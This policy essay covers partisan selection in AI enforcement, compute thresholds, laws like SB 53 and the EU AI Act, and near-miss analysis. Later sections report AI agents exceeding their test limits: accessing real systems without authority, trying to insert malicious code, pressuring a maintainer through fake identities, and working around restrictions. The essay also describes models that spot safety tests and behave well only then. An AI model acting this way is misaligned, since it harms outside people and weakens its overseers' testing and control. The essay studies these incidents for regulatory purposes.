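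Missouri's consumer protection inquiry into how chatbots rank Trump would have had trouble in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator it accused of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. Officials may not threaten enforcement to make a private company suppress speech that the government could not suppress itself. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that this rule applied to the Missouri inquiry. But Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought that companies might give in anyway, and that the documents they handed over could be used to embarrass them. A narrow case can therefore put political pressure on a company even if it would fail in court.

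### The coalitions against OpenAI

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are Republicans, and the other, Arizona's, is a Democrat. Newsroom America contrasts this group with the 42 attorneys general who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, and describes a "notable partisan cast". Xinhua calls the same suits bipartisan, which is true only because Arizona's attorney general joined them.

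| Action | Subject | Attorneys general | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits against Meta, 2023 | Harm to children on social media | 42 | Both |
| Letter to AI companies, August 2025 | Sexual conversations with children | 44 | Both |
| Subpoena to OpenAI, June 2026 | Data, minors, advertising and safety | 42 | Both |
| Letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents escaping a test environment | 15 | All Republican |
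| Suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | Many alleged failures | 8 | Seven Republicans, one Democrat |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Mainly escaping agents | 1 | Democrat |

Republicans hold a little over half of the state attorney general offices, so eight attorneys general picked at random would include at least seven Republicans roughly one time in 20. But attorneys general recruit colleagues they already work with. Six of the eight had signed the August letter about escaped agents, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office led, so the suits may have come from an existing Republican group. Some Democrats may also have preferred to wait for the results of the 42-state investigation.

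The table gives little support to the idea that narrow cases attract broader coalitions. The August 2026 letter dealt with one incident, and no Democrat signed it. Yet California's Democratic attorney general sued over the same failure three months later. Officials in both parties evidently thought the escaping agents warranted action, though they acted separately. That would make it hard for OpenAI to dismiss the concern as partisan.

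### Anthropic's warning to investors

In the documents it published in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions. The filing does not name Trump, who had mocked Anthropic's chief executive in September as a "perfect little angel".

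The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the filing became public. Curi thought this appeared to confirm the company's warning. But the FTC had sent similar demands to OpenAI and people at other AI companies. Anthropic had recently disclosed incidents involving its models, so a neutral agency could have had good reason to ask about them.

The warning doesn't prove much by itself either. Companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes. Any company under investigation also has an incentive to call it political.

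The government's action in June 2026 is harder to treat as routine. It moved to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models because of security fears, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) calls the move an unprecedented intervention in a leading AI lab. The fears may have been justified. But when a government acts on a concern about a model's capabilities, outsiders have no failure count to compare with those of rival models, so it is harder for them to tell whether the government picked the right company.

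### Whether cases survive a change of government

A new administration can undo a case as well as decline to bring one. In September 2024, the FTC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to bring a case against Rytr, whose AI tool drafted customer reviews. They approved the final order that December, after their party had lost the presidential election. Trump removed the remaining Democratic commissioners in March 2025. By December, only two commissioners were left, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They voted 2–0 to cancel the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes that the cancellation was the first FTC action under the White House's instruction to review old orders.

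The two commissioners gave legal reasons as well as political ones in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. The tool also had honest uses, such as preparing a first draft. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024 and chaired the agency by 2025, had argued that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), objected to using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

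In the same month as the Rytr case, the FTC announced another narrow case, accusing DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a lawyer. All five commissioners voted for that complaint, and when the two Republicans cancelled Rytr's order, they cited DoNotPay's order as an example of proper enforcement. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that a narrow case lasts longer if the agency can show that a company deceived its customers and if officials from both parties support it from the start.

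Nobody appears to have tested statistically whether NHTSA's penalties depend on the party in power. *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, published in 2019 by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, asserts that they do. It counts ten penalties totaling more than $404 million in 2015 under President Obama, one of $20,000 in 2018 under President Trump, and none in 2007 under President George W. Bush.

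But the penalties had already collapsed in 2016, when Obama was still in office and the largest was $1 million. The scandals over GM's ignition switches and Takata's airbags could explain much of the earlier peak. The consultancy's own count of new investigations fits its theory poorly. It fell from 123 in 2008, Bush's last full year, to 28 in 2016, then rose slightly to 34 in 2018. The presidency has also changed hands too few times to separate the effect of party from everything else.

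The Tesla cases provide some evidence of continuity between administrations. NHTSA opened its visibility case under President Biden and upgraded it under Trump. It also opened the red-light case under Trump, although Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. An agency can still protect a company by not opening a case, and outsiders can't count how often that happens.

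### Why courts rarely review a decision not to act

American courts rarely make an agency explain why it left a company alone. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that the agency had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review such a refusal.

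The Court reasoned that an agency is better placed than a judge to decide how to spend its staff and money, whether it is likely to win and whether a case fits its priorities. It also reasoned that an agency that doesn't act isn't using its power to take away anyone's liberty or property. Judges can step in if Congress has limited the agency's discretion, for example by specifying when it must act. The Court left open whether they could also step in if an agency's policy were so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

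In 1988 the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to NHTSA. A consumer group wanted the agency to reopen its investigation of Ford cars that slipped from park into reverse, the case it had settled without a recall. The agency declined, and the court refused to review that decision.

Courts also offer little help to companies that an agency does pursue. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a car parts company argued that an order against it should wait until its competitors faced similar orders. The Supreme Court said the FTC could decide whether to proceed against one firm at a time, unless it had plainly abused its discretion. A company can still argue that officials targeted it for its political views, but it would need evidence of their motives.

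Most of this makes sense, because an agency with twenty investigators can't pursue every violation at once. But it means a company may have no remedy if officials spare a rival for political reasons, so protection against such favoritism has to come mainly from how the agency works.

### Safeguards against partisan selection

An agency can publish its selection criteria before it looks at any company. The criteria should include how severe and frequent the failure is, and whether a recognised standard for the right behaviour already exists. That last criterion would have ruled out Missouri's case. Officials can easily bend criteria they weigh in private, so the agency should also record which signals it rejected and why. It could publish the record after a year or two, when this would do less harm to companies that were never investigated.

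Sending the same questions to every chatbot maker makes it harder to single one out. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency should choose the recipients by a rule, such as every company whose chatbot has more than a million American users. Missouri sent similar demands to several companies, but it picked the companies itself.

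Once the answers arrive, investigators should compare failures with use. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states' lawsuits (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so it would attract about half of the complaints even if it were no worse than its rivals. Suppose a market leader has 50 per cent of use and 500 of 1,000 complaints about delusions, while a small rival has 5 per cent of use and 100 complaints. The leader's share of complaints equals its share of use, while the rival's is twice its share of use. The agency could reasonably start with the leader because fixing its product could prevent more failures, but it should give that reason and not imply that the leader's product is the most dangerous.

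Written reasons for closing a case let outsiders check the agency's work if they can also see the data. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot case in January 2017, it reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Tesla introduced Autosteer, its automatic steering feature. Tesla cited the figure for more than a year. Randy Whitfield, a statistician, asked for the underlying data and had to sue for it. Getting it took him 641 days.

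Tesla had not supplied the exact mileage at which many cars received Autosteer, so NHTSA could not classify some miles as before or after. It left those miles out of its totals. Most of them were driven before Autosteer, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. For example, if cars have 10 crashes in 10 million miles, the rate is one per million miles, but it appears to be two per million if half of the miles are missing.

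Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete records. Among these, Whitfield found that the crash rate had risen by 59 per cent. This small group may not have been typical, so the result doesn't establish that Autosteer caused crashes, but it does show that NHTSA had no sound basis for its claim. Safety Research & Strategies, whose founder often works with Whitfield, saw this as a sign that the agency was promoting the industry it regulated. The agency may instead have made a simple mistake, which nobody outside it could have found without the data.

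Independent auditors can examine records that the public can't. In 2018 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that 46 per cent of the recall notices it sampled did not explain how the manufacturer had decided which vehicles to include. NHTSA's staff had missed every one of these gaps. An auditor could test for political bias more directly by removing company names from a sample of old signals and asking a separate team which ones deserve a case. If the team chose signals that the agency had not pursued, the agency would have to explain why it spared those companies.

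The auditor also has to be independent of the administration it checks. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Department of Transportation. GAO, which works for Congress, would be harder for a president to remove from the job. An agency could give GAO the list of rejected signals every year, without waiting for a scandal.

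## Dangers that show no pattern in advance

An auditor can ask why an agency rejected a signal, but some dangers, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, may never produce one. By contrast, an agency can count, compare and correct red-light violations because society survives each one.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. By the calculation used earlier for road deaths, ten years without a catastrophe show with 95 per cent confidence only that catastrophes happen less often than about once every three years. Even that conclusion holds only if the models stay the same throughout.

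Narrow cases may also take staff away from more serious dangers. Suppose an agency can work on either a failure that kills 100 people a year or a possible catastrophe that would kill a million. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, it accounts for an average of 1,000 deaths a year and should get the staff. At 1 in 100,000, the average falls to 10. Nobody can estimate the chance closely enough to choose between those figures, so the calculation can support almost any allocation. The agency's incentives, however, favor the narrow cases. Complaints come with victims' names and closed cases appear in the annual report, but officials who prevent a catastrophe may never be able to show that they did.

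Regulators can sometimes act before they see the harm. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and kept sending the application back, which restarted the clock. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey could hold up the application without a pattern of birth defects to point to because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

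### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

Capability-based oversight applies some of this approach to AI. A law sets a capability threshold, and developers of models above it must assess the risks. Stricter versions add outside testing and let an authority stop a release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is among the milder versions. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state can't stop a release, but it can penalise a company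 that breaks its own published plan.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that SB 53 makes companies produce evidence for later laws because lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

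The EU goes further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add smaller models based on their abilities or reach. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with the fines and orders described earlier. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which can lead the Commission to test it before any incident. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge them.

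In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a stricter American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI development to slow down but opposes a general pause. Under the proposal, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release or even its training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.

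Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that this period would last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, by the company's own methods | Yes | Yes, from the start of training or internal use |
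| Testing by outsiders | Not required | The Commission may test | Required |
| Power to stop a model | None | Restriction or withdrawal | Blocking of release or training |

The power to stop a model does little good if the testers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the US government's AI testing centre must evaluate each model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Kelsey had a similar deadline but could restart it.

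### Why computing power is a weakening measure

Lawmakers chose computing power because a company can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called it an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models pose little danger and some small ones may pose a lot.

The proxy has become less reliable since then. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, once took 90 to 99 per cent of the computing power used in training. Developers now also improve models in other ways, such as training them on a stronger model's outputs, and regulators often don't count the computing power this uses.

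Developers are also learning to build capable models with less computation. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure doesn't cover all of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

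A fixed computing threshold can quickly go out of date. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26/3^*n* in *n* years. After two years that is about 1.1 × 10^25, and soon afterwards a company could build a model of the same ability without reaching even the EU's threshold.

Lowering the threshold brings in more models, including many harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. Sacks said this threshold was about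 a hundredth of what leading models use, but the gap appears much smaller for some leading models, based on Anthropic's figures.

An authority could also base limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could end up with very different abilities.

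### Tests that can underestimate a model

According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Testers have to measure this directly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a trial that asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those helped by the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. Anthropic could act before anyone was hurt, but it ran the trial, set the threshold and judged the result itself.

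A failed test doesn't show that a model is unable to do something, because the tester may have stopped too early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

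Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI acknowledges this about its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of real situations, recognises a fraction *w* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only *m*(1 − *w*) of their tests. If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests, a measured rate of 1 per cent means a real rate of 10 per cent. Watching models in actual use would help, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

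Investigators in narrow cases have the same problem when they rely on tests, but they can also use records of what the product did to real people. An agency that blocks a model for its capabilities may have only tests, and the company can dispute every one.

### Regulating conduct or regulating the developer

Some critics would regulate how people use AI rather than its capabilities. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, partly shared this view when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Wang and colleagues also favour regulating uses. Regulators who take this approach can rely on existing laws against poisoning people and breaking into computers.

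This works when the threat of punishment deters people and the damage is limited. It is much weaker against someone willing to die in an attack, or when the damage is too great for any company to pay for. It also assumes that someone decided to misuse the model. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody had told the agents to attack the platform, and their models were not yet on sale, so a rule about how customers use AI would not have covered it.

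In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI developers as organisations, with rules triggered by a measure such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks instead of approving each loan. An AI supervisor could look at a developer's unreleased models, security and incident handling together. Accountants can check spending, and a company can't get below the threshold simply by training its models more efficiently.

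A test based on company size would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply or steals one. Existing laws and proposals therefore tend to combine tests. Quartz (2026) describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June, that covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The company limits answer much of Sacks's objection about small firms, but they would leave out a dangerous model from a company below both amounts.

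Supervisors also need a standard to enforce. An order to manage risks properly would invite the objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*, that the order was too vague to enforce. Supervisors who work inside a company for years may also become too sympathetic to it. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know exactly what form they would take, so a law written then might have been ineffective.

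### Precursors as failure classes

An agency can use narrow methods on some catastrophic risks if those risks have precursors, which are minor failures or near misses that share a mechanism with a much worse failure. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and nothing melted. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. An enforcement case over the Davis-Besse incident could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

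Minor failures help predict a serious one only if they share its mechanism. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries. Those injuries were mostly from things like slips and falls, so their frequency was little help in judging whether a tower might overfill with fuel. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong answers about tax are a poor guide to whether it could help build a weapon.

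### AI agents that act on live systems

AI agents acting without authority on other people's systems are a better candidate. AISI had such an incident in July 2026, during a security exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

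The most serious run was an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's own tests had also gone wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

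An agency could define the failure class as follows:

- **Behaviour:** an agent accesses, changes or tries to change a system outside its task without permission from whoever controls the system, or deceives a real person in order to do so.
- **Conditions:** the agent has a live connection and is working on a task, in testing or in ordinary use. Nobody has told it to attack that target.
- **Products:** all agents running on the company's models, including unreleased ones.
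- **Harm:** intrusion, damage or deception, including attempts that fail.

The definition leaves out what the model believed about its target. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. If an agency excluded these cases, an attack could fall outside the class just because the model had reasoned that its target wasn't real.

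Investigators would then need a denominator, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Count | Incidents | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | About 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

All three rates can be correct. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably come from agents that had no way of reaching the internet, while the UK test gave every agent an open connection and a reason to use it. The most useful denominator is the number of runs in which an agent had live access and could have gained something by exceeding its limits. The UK sample is also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5 is wide, from about 11 to 35 per cent, and applies only to one exercise with safeguards off.

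Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found unsanctioned actions in ten. Anthropic's figures imply that only one of those ten was among the 79 runs of other models. In that run, an OpenAI model took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that Mythos 5 behaved worse than its rivals on this task. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other providers' models, so a remedy for Anthropic alone would leave part of the problem unsolved.

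### What the agent cases could and could not show

A good investigation could establish which barriers failed and how long each company took to notice. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed a set of connected transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Investigators could also replay the incidents with one condition changed at a time, to separate the model's behaviour from errors in the setup. Either could contribute to a much worse incident, so fixing either might prevent one.

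AISI paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. These changes make it harder for the model to escape but don't change its tendency to try, so an agency should measure the two separately.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from these incidents is much harder. The expected number of catastrophes a year is *a* × *b* × *c*, where *a* is the number of unauthorised actions a year, *b* is the share that reach a critical system such as a hospital network, and *c* is the chance that every remaining safeguard then fails. With 1,000 actions, a share of 1 per cent and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the result is 0.01, or one a century. If there are actually 10,000 actions, and the safeguards fail one time in 100, the same share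 gives one catastrophe a year. Investigators could estimate *a*, and perhaps *b*, from logs, but they would have little evidence about *c*.

After an incident at a power plant, America's nuclear regulator similarly calculates the chance that the remaining equipment would have failed and let the core melt. It treats the incident as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. It can do this because engineers know what equipment a plant has and how often each part fails. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent, and the next version of the agent may behave differently.

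The count also includes only agents that someone caught, so it would miss one that hid its actions well. These cases would be little help in assessing the danger from biological weapons, where the mechanism is different and a model could do harm just by answering a question, so that danger still requires capability tests.

### What aviation does with near misses

Air safety officials have an advantage over AI and nuclear regulators because they can measure how close two aircraft came, and anything that brings aircraft within a few hundred feet of each other could also make them collide. When an AI agent changes the wrong file, regulators have no similar way to measure how close it came to causing a disaster.

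The airline industry also learned why companies must share reports of near misses. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss. The crash led to the NASA reporting scheme described earlier. AI companies need a similar scheme, because the same test builder or configuration error may turn up at more than one company.

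Even excellent records don't prevent accidents if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing records of about 944,000 commercial flights at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases, or about one per 11,000 flights, a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The aviation regulator already had data on the number of close calls, the number of flights and how a collision could happen, but it had left the helicopter route open. An agency that collects reports of escaped AI agents should therefore decide in advance how many reports will lead it to order a change.
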